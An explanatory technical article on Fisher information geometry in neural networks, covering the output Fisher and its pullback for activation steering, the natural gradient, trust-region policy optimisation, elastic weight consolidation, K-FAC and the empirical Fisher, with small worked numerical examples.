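# Fisher information geometry for steering and editing the internals of neural networks

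## What Fisher information measures, and why Euclidean size can mislead

Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to a small change in the numbers that determine it. In a neural network, researchers can use it to measure an internal change by how far the change moves the network's predictions rather than by how much it alters the internal numbers. They use this measure and the geometry that follows from it to train networks, merge several networks into one, edit what a model has learned and steer a model's behaviour while it runs.

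Most of this work concerns language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It consists of a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, the activation h. In a transformer, the usual design, every layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream. The final activation is the last hidden state, z. The output layer holds one vector w_a for each token a in the vocabulary, and the inner product w_aᵀz (plus a constant in some models) is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

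p_a = exp(w_aᵀz) / Σ_b exp(w_bᵀz)

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing the weights. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common method, which replaces an activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with a concept such as truthfulness or refusal, and α is a strength that the experimenter chooses. The size of such an intervention is usually measured by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with steering to this flat view of activation space, including vectors that work at one layer but fail at another, and unintended changes to unrelated behaviour. Experiments are needed to test that diagnosis, but it is much easier to show that steps of equal Euclidean length can have very unequal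 effects.

### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

The standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's prediction before an intervention and p′ the prediction after it,

KL(p‖p′) = Σ_a p_a log(p_a / p′_a)

The divergence is the average log-probability lost by using p′ to predict tokens drawn from p. It is zero only when the two predictions agree, and its unit is the nat with natural logarithms.

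For a softmax there is an exact shortcut, from which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, begin. Write A(z) for the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Then for a change δ in the last hidden state,

KL = A(z + δ) − A(z) − ∇A(z)ᵀδ

The right-hand side is the gap between A at the new point and a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. Expand A(z + δ) to second order and the constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

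KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H = ∇²A(z)

Differentiating A once gives the mean token vector under the current prediction, w̄ = Σ_a p_a w_a. Differentiating again gives the covariance of the token vectors:

H = Σ_a p_a (w_a − w̄)(w_a − w̄)ᵀ

This matrix is the output Fisher. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives it from the textbook definition of Fisher information, the average outer product of the gradient of log p_a with itself. That gradient is w_a − w̄, so the average is the same covariance matrix. The step δ changes the logit of token a by w_aᵀδ, and δᵀHδ is the variance of those changes over tokens drawn from the model's own prediction. A step therefore moves the output to the extent that it changes the logits of probable tokens by different amounts.

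A metric, in this setting, is a rule that attaches a symmetric matrix M to every point and gives a small step δ the length √(δᵀMδ). With M equal to the identity, the length is the Euclidean norm. With M = H it is the Fisher norm. (Strictly, a metric must give every nonzero step a positive length. H can give zero, which makes the Fisher norm a seminorm.)

### Three tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last hidden state is the three logits. To second order, raising token a's logit by 1 then produces a KL divergence of ½p_a(1 − p_a) between the old and new output distributions.

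| Step | Euclidean norm | Fisher norm | Quadratic cost (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first logit by 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Raise the second logit by 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.041 | 0.054 |
| Raise the third logit by 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Raise all three by 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The longest step in the table leaves the output distribution unchanged because it adds the same amount to every logit, and a softmax depends only on differences between logits. Among the steps of length 1, the exact change in the output distribution varies more than sevenfold in size. The formula is off by roughly 30% in some rows, and its error grows for larger steps.

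Raising the third logit nearly triples that token's probability, from 0.010 to 0.027, but the KL divergence is small because the token was rare to begin with. A small Fisher norm therefore doesn't rule out a large relative change in a rare token's probability, which matters if that particular token is important.

### Carrying the measure back to earlier layers

Steering usually acts on a middle layer, far from the softmax. The link between the two is the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the last hidden state for a small change at the earlier layer. An intervention δ on the activation h arrives at the top as approximately Jδ. Put Jδ in place of δ in the formula above and the cost becomes

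KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback of the output Fisher metric through the intervening layers. The curvature of those layers affects the KL divergence only at third order, because the KL divergence has no first-order term in the change in outputs.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the formula in real networks by comparing predicted with measured KL in 99 cases. These covered 11 models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with injections at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth. With no fitted constant, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This strongly supports the formula for small steps, but the models were small and the test deliberately excluded large steps.

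*Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) tested whether activation changes of similar size have unequal effects in practice. It paired sentence edits that kept the original meaning with edits that changed it, with both edits in a pair moving the activation by Euclidean distances within 10% of each other. The meaning-changing edit moved the predictions at least twice as far in 5.8% of pairs in a LLaMA-3 model, 12.6% in Qwen2.5, 17.1% in Gemma and 24.1% in Mistral. Among such pairs at one Gemma layer, the median ratio was 187.5. These percentages leave out pairs in which the meaning-preserving edit had the larger effect, so they do not capture the whole spread. But a large majority of pairs had no twofold gap in this direction, and Tanvir and Zhong do not claim that length and effect are unrelated. Euclidean length looks like a usable rough guide to effect, though it is sometimes badly wrong.

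In the extreme case, the output layer barely responds to a direction, so even a large change along it hardly alters the prediction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes such directions and cautions that they may still play a role in the network's internal computation. That caution applies to every use of G, because the Fisher norm measures only the effect on predictions.

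### The same network in other coordinates

A more basic problem with Euclidean length is that it can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. If we replace the activation h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and have the later layers begin by undoing A, every output is unchanged. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that Euclidean angles between directions depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. At the last hidden state, only the token vectors have to change to compensate for A. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the same constant vector from all the token vectors also leaves the softmax unchanged.

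In the three-token model, double the third coordinate of z and halve the third token's vector. The predictions are as before. The step that raises the third logit by 1 now has Euclidean norm 2, while its Fisher norm is still 0.10. This is general. The step becomes Aδ, the metric becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, and in the product δᵀGδ the factors of A cancel. (Methods that add a multiple of the identity to G to make it invertible, a device called damping, give some of this invariance away.)

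How much this matters in practice depends on what one measures and where in the network one measures it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the changes of coordinates that preserve them. Uniform rescaling preserves cosines but not norms or intervention sizes, which are preserved only by shifts, rotations and reflections. Standard attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors through inner products, and any invertible change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. Euclidean lengths at those sites therefore give no information about the function that the model computes. This change of coordinates does not affect the residual stream, where most steering happens.

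Training produces one set of weights, and the geometry of those weights seems to be a fact about that model, even if other coordinates were possible. Yao and colleagues accept this, and ask only that anyone who generalises from such a fact show that it is stable across training runs. A steering strength α tuned on one layer of one model will still work there, but problems arise when the same value is used elsewhere. Yao and colleagues compare two well-known steering methods. Contrastive Activation Addition equalises vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, although residual-stream norms grow with depth. Activation Addition does not normalise its vector at all, so the same coefficient produces different displacements in the two methods.

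### Why the Fisher metric and not another

Picozzi notes that any metric on the output distributions, properly pulled back to activation space, would transform consistently under a change of activation coordinates. Coordinate independence alone therefore does not single out the Fisher metric. The argument for Fisher in particular rests on a theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov.

Suppose a printer sets the first token in one of two typefaces, chosen at random with fixed probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The three outcomes become four, but the typeface carries no information about the model, so a sensible distance between predictions should not change. The Fisher–Rao metric gives a small change u_a in each probability p_a the squared length Σ_a u_a²/p_a, which equals δᵀHδ when the change comes from a step δ in the last hidden state. Before the split, a change u in the first token's probability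 contributes u²/0.90, or 1.11u². After the split, the two typefaces contribute (0.6u)²/0.54 + (0.4u)²/0.36, which is also 1.11u². The first token's contribution to the plain squared length, however, falls from u² to 0.52u².

Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one that passes every test of this kind. The conditions are these:

- The number of outcomes is finite and every outcome has positive probability.
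- The metric varies continuously with the distribution and gives every nonzero change in the probabilities a positive length.
- One rule covers every number of outcomes at once, and it is unchanged whenever someone relabels outcomes or splits them by fixed probabilities.

The proof starts at the uniform distribution, where invariance under relabelling the outcomes leaves only one possible form for the metric. Splitting outcomes into equally likely parts extends that form to all rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest. A softmax over a finite vocabulary meets the theorem's conditions on the distributions. *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) notes that the exact statement and its proof become delicate with infinitely many outcomes. Other versions of the theorem use different conditions. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information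 metric* (2013) restates the finite case in terms of sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that lose no information about the distribution. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that requiring invariance under all sufficient statistics may be too strong for exponential families, which include softmax distributions.

The theorem treats tokens only as labels, regardless of their meaning. If "yeah" and "no" start out equally likely, moving a little probability from "yes" to "yeah" covers the same Fisher distance as moving the same amount from "yes" to "no".

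### Where the pullback came from

C. R. Rao proposed Fisher information as a metric on families of distributions in 1945, and Shun-ichi Amari later built much of the field of information geometry on it. The idea of carrying an output metric back into a network's hidden space came through work on image generators, which turn a short vector of latent variables into a picture. In *Latent Space Oddity* (2017), Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg observed that straight-line distance between latent vectors can put two different handwritten digits close together just because they sit on either side of a class boundary. They instead measured a latent step by how far it moves the picture, which gives the metric JᵀJ (with a second term for the generator's own uncertainty). On three sets of digits, clustering by this distance raised the score from 65–78% to 81–94%.

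They still measured differences at the output by plain distance between pictures. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) replaced that distance with the Fisher–Rao metric on the generator's output distributions, which extended the method to generators of categorical and other non-Gaussian data. Its formula has the same form as G = JᵀHJ. Wang and colleagues then replaced the generator with the upper layers of a transformer and its softmax.

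### Direction and size

An intervention has a direction and a size, and a metric can choose either one or both. Papers often run the two together.

Suppose we want to raise the third logit by 1 relative to the second in the three-token model. The concept gradient, the direction in which this score rises fastest per unit of Euclidean length, lowers the second logit by 0.5 and raises the third by 0.5. The exact KL is 0.011 nats. Under the Fisher metric, the steepest direction gives the same gain by lowering the second logit by 0.1 and raising the third by 0.9. This step is longer in Euclidean terms, but its KL is only 0.006 nats because the probability of the dominant first token barely changes. The metric determines the direction of the step, and the required gain of 1 then determines its length.

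The Fisher metric can also set the size of a change whose direction is already fixed. For example, raising the first logit by about 0.33 uses the same Fisher norm as raising the third logit by a full unit. An experimenter can scale any ordinary steering vector this way, or can take a direction from the Fisher metric and scale it to a fixed Euclidean length. An experiment that shows a benefit from one of these choices is not yet evidence for the other.

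## The natural gradient and limits on output change

At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient g, which lists how fast some objective rises with each weight, and turns it into a change δ in the weights. Ordinary gradient methods move along g itself, so they treat a unit change in any weight as the same size. The natural gradient, which Amari and collaborators pioneered, is the step that increases the objective most for a given change in the model's predictions.

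A change δ in the weights affects the predictions on every prompt, so the Fisher matrix F for weights uses gradients with respect to the weights and averages over a chosen set of prompts as well as over tokens. Then ½δᵀFδ approximates the average KL divergence over those prompts.

### Deriving the step

For a small step, the objective rises by about gᵀδ. The problem is therefore to

maximise gᵀδ subject to ½δᵀFδ ≤ ε

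where ε is a budget in nats. The best step spends the whole budget, since any remainder would allow a longer step with a larger gain. We can therefore treat the limit as an equality and introduce a multiplier λ:

gᵀδ − λ(½δᵀFδ − ε)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives g = λFδ, or δ = (1/λ)F⁻¹g. This fixes the direction. Putting it back into ½δᵀFδ = ε gives gᵀF⁻¹g / (2λ²) = ε, which fixes λ, and the step is

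δ = √(2ε / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

The step's Fisher norm is always √(2ε), whatever the size of the gradient. Quadrupling ε doubles the step's length without changing its direction, which depends on F. F also appears under the square root, but there it only determines what multiple of F⁻¹g meets the limit ε. Replacing F with the identity gives a step along the ordinary gradient with a fixed Euclidean length.

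Pascanu and Bengio (2013), in *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks*, derive the natural gradient in this way, by fixing the KL change at each step. Picozzi solves the reverse problem, which fixes the gain at b and minimises the cost. The answer, bF⁻¹g / (gᵀF⁻¹g), has the same direction, but the required gain now sets the size. (Picozzi's version uses a damped F.)

Suppose a model has two weights and F is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so a unit change in the first weight produces 100 times as much KL as a unit change in the second. Suppose also that the objective rises equally fast with both weights, so g = (1, 1). If the KL limit is 0.005 nats, the natural gradient step is about (0.001, 0.0995) and raises the objective by 0.10. A step along g with the same KL is about (0.01, 0.01) and raises the objective by 0.02. A step along g would need 25.5 times the KL to match the natural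 gradient step's increase.

That is also the worst case for this F. Picozzi proves that if the squared Fisher norm of a unit step always lies between m and M, the Euclidean step has at most (M + m)²/(4Mm) times the squared Fisher norm of the natural step for the same gain. The two steps coincide when g is an eigenvector of F. The natural step's advantage therefore depends on g as well as on how much F varies across directions.

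### Trust regions, and why they need a check

The best-known use of a KL budget comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training raises the expected total reward. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits how far a single update can move the policy. It estimates a new policy's reward from the states the old policy visited. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so the estimate is reliable only when the two policies are similar.

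They proved that the true reward is at least the estimate minus C times the largest KL divergence at any state. Here C = 4aγ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on future rewards and a is the largest advantage, meaning the most that any single action changes the expected reward relative to the policy's average. At the discount they used, 0.99, C is 39,600a, and a penalty of that strength would permit only tiny steps. They therefore gave up the guarantee and set a budget of 0.01 nats on the average KL over visited states. Each update then goes as follows:

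1. Solve Fs = g approximately for the direction s. The conjugate gradient method does this in about ten rounds, using products of F with vectors and never the whole matrix.
2. Multiply s by √(2ε / sᵀFs), the length from the derivation above.
3. Compute the actual KL and the estimated gain at the new weights. If the KL is over budget or the estimate has not improved, shrink the step and try again.

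The third stage is necessary because the first two rely on approximations that hold only for small steps. The quadratic formula can understate the true KL, as it did for the second logit in the three-token example, so a step that the formula places exactly at the limit can exceed it. Schulman and colleagues found that without the check, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy's performance.

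They also ran a test that bears directly on size. The older natural policy gradient uses the same direction but multiplies F⁻¹g by a constant. If the gradient doubles, the KL of that step quadruples, whereas a step with a fixed budget keeps the same predicted KL. They tried constants spaced by factors of three and kept the best. The older method did well at balancing a pole and at swimming in simulation, but it never learned to move a hopping or a walking robot forward. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) learned all four tasks. The policies had fewer than 10,000 weights, with five runs per method, and the comparison doesn't separate the fixed budget from the check that enforces it. Still, it is good evidence that the rule for size can matter a great deal when the direction stays the same. (On seven Atari games, with one run each, TRPO beat earlier methods only on some.)

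According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), a limit is more practical than a penalty because it is hard to find one penalty strength that suits different problems, or even the whole of one training run. The paper reports that a fixed KL penalty was not enough to get TRPO's steady improvement from ordinary gradients alone. The TRPO recipe has changed little. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same formula for the step's length and then shrinks the step in the same way. In 2026, Picozzi applied the idea to activations, recomputing the direction after every step and limiting the measured KL of each step to 0.02 nats.

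### Protecting earlier tasks

Limiting the KL divergence of each step does not limit the total change in a model's output. KL grows with the square of the distance, so ten steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction produce a total KL of roughly 1 nat from the starting point, if F stays about constant. Preserving what a model has already learned therefore requires measuring KL from a fixed point.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, did this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an earlier task when a network trains on a new one. Suppose training on task A ends at weights θ_A. While training on task B, EWC minimises

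L_B(θ) + (c/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, F_i is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for task A, and c sets how much the old task counts. Apart from c, the second term is half the squared Fisher norm of the total change since task A. It therefore approximates how far the network's predictions on task A have moved, except that a diagonal ignores interactions between weights.

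The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given both datasets, the log-probability of the weights is the log-likelihood of B's data plus the log-probability of the weights given A's data, up to a constant. The second term contains everything that A's data reveal about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated the distribution of the weights given A's data with a Gaussian that has mean θ_A and precision (inverse variance) F_i for each weight. The negative logarithm of this Gaussian is the quadratic penalty, up to a constant.

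They tested it on handwritten digits, with a different fixed scrambling of the pixels for each task. Plain training soon forgot the first task. A penalty that constrained every weight equally preserved much of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. The Fisher-weighted penalty let the network learn the second task while retaining the first. The two penalties have the same form and differ only in which weights they constrain most, so this experiment tests the effect of direction, as the robot experiment tested the effect of size. In a harder test on sets of ten Atari games, agents without EWC never learned to play more than one game, and their total score stayed below 1 out of 10. Agents with EWC learned several games, but the penalty wasn't the only thing helping them, because they also had a module for recognising the current game and a few weights specific to each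 game.

Recent work has mostly revisited the diagonal approximation. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a single outer product for diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, which keeps some of the interactions between parameters that a diagonal discards. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) asked whether even the diagonal was worth computing, since Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, already keeps a running average of squared gradients. They used that average in place of the Fisher diagonal in five applications, and it performed about as well as the diagonal and better than methods with no Fisher information. These penalties evidently remain useful with a fairly crude estimate of F.

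### Whether the geometry explains faster training

Researchers first used the natural gradient to train networks in fewer steps. The full Fisher matrix is far too large for a modern network, so they rely on approximations such as K-FAC, which splits each layer's Fisher matrix into two smaller factors. The usual explanation for needing fewer steps is that the natural gradient is the steepest direction in the space of predictions, and that this direction doesn't depend on how the network is parameterised.

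Martens (2014) finds this explanation inadequate in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*. It is exact only for infinitely small steps, and it gives no obvious reason why the steepest direction in that space should lower the loss faster over a realistic step. Matrices other than the Fisher matrix also make an optimiser approximately independent of the parameterisation.

Martens argues instead that F works because it approximates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian averages the second derivatives of −log p over the tokens in the data, and F averages them over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. When the model predicts well, the two averages are close, so the natural gradient is nearly a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. This also explains why damping proved crucial in practice,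 since it keeps the step where the quadratic approximation is accurate. But Martens leaves open why F works so much better than the exact Hessian it is supposed to approximate.

The two accounts use the same formula but require different prompts. F should be computed on the training data when it approximates the curvature of the loss, and on reference prompts, where behaviour should stay the same, when it is used to limit side effects. Evidence that the natural gradient trains a model faster is therefore not evidence that it preserves the model's other behaviour, or vice versa.

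A result on fine-tuning language models also counts against treating the full natural gradient as the only correct choice. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small update to them, the product of two thin matrices. *Between Gradient and Natural Gradient* (Liu and Ghezelbash, 2026) studies how to initialise that update from the gradient on the new task. Some existing methods use the raw gradient, while others first divide out an estimate of the curvature, and Liu and Ghezelbash show that these are points on one continuum. In the two-weight example, no curvature correction gives the direction (1, 1), a half-strength correction gives (0.1, 1) and the full natural gradient gives (0.01, 1).

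When they tuned the strength of the curvature correction, their method matched or beat full fine-tuning on five language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small model, and was competitive with the best alternatives on school mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They conclude that this strength should be tuned. Their work is about the starting point of fine-tuning and does not show which optimiser is best for the rest of the run.

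Adam also falls on this continuum. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which resembles dividing by the square root of the Fisher matrix's diagonal entry for that weight. The resemblance is only loose because, as Li and colleagues point out, Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, and its running average includes gradients computed at earlier values of the weights. Adam still uses some curvature information, so comparing it with the natural gradient doesn't show the effect of using curvature information versus using none.

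### Natural-gradient fine-tuning

Picozzi applied the natural gradient to LoRA to limit side effects. The method computes damped steps for both thin matrices, using exact products with the Fisher matrix rather than an approximation such as K-FAC. Picozzi reports two comparisons, both on Pythia models.

| | Against Adam | Against tuned AdamW with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 410 million parameters | 70 million parameters |
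| Rank of the correction | 16 | 4 |
| What is matched | On-target change | Training gain, at three levels |
| What is measured | Off-target change | Area under the curve of KL on held-out prompts |
| Advantage of the natural gradient | 60–250-fold | 1.57-fold (95% interval 1.14–1.98) |

The two comparisons gave very different numbers largely because their baselines differ. The first baseline, plain Adam, optimizes only the training objective, which does not penalize changes elsewhere, whereas the natural gradient method is built to limit output change. The second baseline was AdamW, a variant of Adam, and its loss included an explicit KL penalty, which Picozzi tuned. Both methods in the second comparison were therefore set up to preserve the model's predictions, and the natural gradient still did better, with about 36% less area under the curve. The experiment used eight random seeds and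 16 held-out prompts.

The gap was 60-fold against the baseline without a KL penalty and 1.57-fold against the one with it, but the model, the rank and the measure also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Running both baselines on one model with one measure would show how much of the larger figure a simple penalty can remove. Until someone does, the smaller figure is the better guide to what the natural gradient adds in practice, since anyone worried about side effects could add a KL penalty to the loss. The penalty needs no Fisher matrix and uses the actual KL, which the Fisher norm only approximates.

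A penalty unrelated to output distance can also help. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) penalises corrections that use only a few of the available directions. At all three penalty strengths tested, this improved prediction of encyclopaedia text, code and mathematics compared with standard LoRA. At the two lower strengths, the model also fitted its training data better. Some methods in the same experiments forgot less mainly because they learned less, which is a good reason to compare methods at equal training gain, as Picozzi did.

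Picozzi judges both comparisons by how little the predictions change, which the natural gradient minimises by construction. Picozzi also measured task transfer and capability retention, but those results did not support any broader claim. Whether a small KL predicts less forgetting is a separate empirical question. Picozzi suggests that developers could build a trust region for post-training by averaging the Fisher matrix over prompts on which behaviour must not change, and using the average to limit each weight update. The LoRA result is a first step towards that, but Picozzi says it does not establish that a model's safety behaviour would survive.

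## Estimating the Fisher matrix in large models

The natural gradient and the Fisher penalty both need F, which has a row and a column for every weight. A linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an ordinary size in a language model, has 16.8 million weights. Its block of F has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take about 1.1 million gigabytes at four bytes each, and using symmetry only halves this. The pullback metric G for a 4,096-dimensional activation takes only 67 megabytes, but it must be recomputed for each prompt. Researchers therefore either approximate these matrices or compute only their products with particular vectors.

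### Diagonals and Kronecker factors

The diagonal has one number per weight, 67 megabytes for this layer, and discards every interaction.

K-FAC keeps some of the interactions. Suppose the layer computes s = Wx, and let u be the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is uxᵀ, so a change D in the weights changes the log-probability by uᵀDx. The exact block of F is the average of uuᵀ ⊗ xxᵀ over prompts and over tokens drawn from the model, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

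F_layer ≈ U ⊗ X, where U = average of uuᵀ and X = average of xxᵀ

The two factors together take up 134 megabytes. U ⊗ X is also easy to invert, because its inverse is U⁻¹ ⊗ X⁻¹. If Q is the gradient for W, the natural gradient step is proportional to U⁻¹QX⁻¹. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and within a layer it is exact only if uuᵀ and xxᵀ are uncorrelated across prompts.

For example, a layer might have two inputs and two outputs, where the outputs are the logits of two tokens. On the first prompt, the input is (1, 0) and the tokens are equally likely. On the second, the input is (0, 1) and the tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. For each prompt, the average of uuᵀ is p(1 − p) times the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, where p is the probability of either token. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the first prompt and 0.09 for the second. K-FAC averages these to 0.17,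 and X is half the identity.

| Change to the weights | Exact squared Fisher norm | Diagonal | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise token 1's weight on input 1 by 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Raise token 1's weight on input 2 by 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| Raise both tokens' weights on input 1 by 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Raise token 1's and lower token 2's weight on input 1 by 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

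The diagonal is correct for changes to single weights, but it gives the same estimate for a change with no effect as for the most disruptive change in the table. K-FAC gives different estimates for those two changes, but it doesn't distinguish between the two inputs because it doesn't capture that input 1 is active only when the model is unsure.

The diagonal's error seems to be more harmful in practice. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks, penalising each update for changing the outputs on the other seven. They then added all eight updates to one model. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no penalty, 80.1% with a diagonal penalty and 85.8% with K-FAC. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used a digit classifier small enough to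 calculate exactly the matrix that K-FAC approximates, and found that K-FAC preserved old abilities about as well as the exact matrix.

K-FAC also needs little data. Porrello and colleagues got no benefit from using more than 128–256 examples per task. Computing the gradient factor exactly took 91.5 seconds for a batch of eight examples, while estimating it from one random sample per example took 0.2 seconds and gave similar final accuracy. Storage is a bigger problem, since the factors grow with the square of the layer's width. Keeping only blocks of each factor reduced their size from about 550 to 70 megabytes but lowered accuracy by roughly one point.

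### Low-rank forms and matrix-vector products

A low-rank approximation keeps a limited number of directions and treats the rest as having no effect on the output. Picozzi builds one by dropping all but the most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. With 512 tokens, G becomes MMᵀ for a matrix M with 512 columns, each of which takes one backward pass through the network. Computing a damped step then requires solving only a 512 × 512 system. But the top 512 tokens held about 90% of the probability on average and did not reach 99% in any tested context. An intervention could therefore raise the probability of a dropped token without increasing the approximate norm.

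The alternative is to compute Gv for a given vector v without forming G. One derivative pass through the upper layers gives Jv, the covariance formula gives H(Jv) from the token vectors, and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. The conjugate gradient method then uses these products to solve for the step, as in TRPO. Picozzi proves that, with damping at 1% of G's largest eigenvalue, 85 iterations are enough to reduce the relative residual to 10⁻⁶, whatever the model's width.

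Using matrix-vector products loses nothing in principle, but the calculation is sensitive to rounding error. In the models tested, the ratio of G's largest to smallest eigenvalue was between 10⁵ and 10⁷. When Picozzi repeated the solve in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.06 to 0.54 with those from 32-bit arithmetic. The full calculation fitted in GPU memory for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used an approximation to steer models of 8 billion parameters. Matrix-vector products also require the model and the prompts each time, whereas a developer can compute a diagonal or K-FAC factors once and share them without sharing the data.

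### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Much of the software for these approximations comes from optimisation, where the target is usually the Gauss–Newton matrix. The chain rule splits the Hessian of the training loss into two parts:

Hessian = average of JₙᵀCₙJₙ + remainder

Here Jₙ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example n with respect to the weights, and Cₙ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The first part is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The remainder contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights.

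For a softmax with output probabilities p and cross-entropy loss, Cₙ is diag(p) − ppᵀ. This matrix does not depend on the correct token, so averaging it over tokens drawn from the model leaves it unchanged, and the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix at any weights, trained or not. The two are equal whenever the loss is a negative log-probability from an exponential family whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. Squared error also meets this condition if the outputs are treated as the means of Gaussians with fixed variance.

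Equality with the full Hessian is much harder to get, because the remainder must be zero. This happens if the network is linear in its weights or fits every example perfectly.

The Gauss–Newton matrix is a classifier's Fisher matrix only if the loss is the classifier's own log-probability. Porrello and colleagues used squared error on the outputs of their image model, which makes Cₙ the identity and weights every output coordinate equally. Their results are good evidence that K-FAC works better than a diagonal approximation, but they don't show that the Fisher metric works better than a Euclidean one at the output.

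### Labels from the model or from the data

The true Fisher averages over labels that the model would produce. Many implementations instead use the label in the data, because training already computes the gradient for that label. The result is called the empirical Fisher.

Suppose a model gives a token probability 0.9. The true Fisher for that token's logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The empirical Fisher is 0.01 if the token is correct and 0.81 if it isn't. These average to 0.09 when the token is correct 90% of the time, so the two matrices agree if the model's probabilities are right. They can differ greatly on training data that a network has nearly memorised. If the model gives a token probability 0.999 and the token is always correct, the true Fisher is 0.001 and the empirical Fisher is a thousandth of that.

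*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) disputes the two standard arguments for substituting the empirical Fisher for the Fisher. One is that the matrices converge as training approaches a minimum. This requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data relative to the model's capacity. Large networks rarely have enough data, and good accuracy does not guarantee that a model can represent the true distribution. In the paper's logistic-regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum for models that classified at least 85% of cases correctly, but accurate for a correctly specified model that classified only 73% correctly.

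The other defence of the empirical Fisher was that it is itself a Gauss–Newton matrix if one treats the correct label's probability b as the network's output and −log b as the loss. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra. But a Gauss–Newton matrix is usually trusted as an approximation to the Hessian because the part it omits vanishes when the fit is perfect. Here that part need not vanish, because the slope of −log b is never zero.

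Far from a minimum, using the empirical Fisher in place of the Fisher can distort both the size and the direction of a step. The empirical Fisher grows with the square of the gradient, so dividing the gradient by it gives a step that shrinks as the gradient grows. Kunstner and colleagues compared the two on three small datasets. The empirical Fisher worked well on one, gave the right direction but a poor step size on another, and gave a step almost opposite to the natural gradient on the third. Because the empirical Fisher measures how much gradients vary between examples, dividing by it may help by shortening steps in noisy directions. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that its practical success has little to do with curvature.

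Sampling one label per example from the model's own predicted distribution gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix, with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher.

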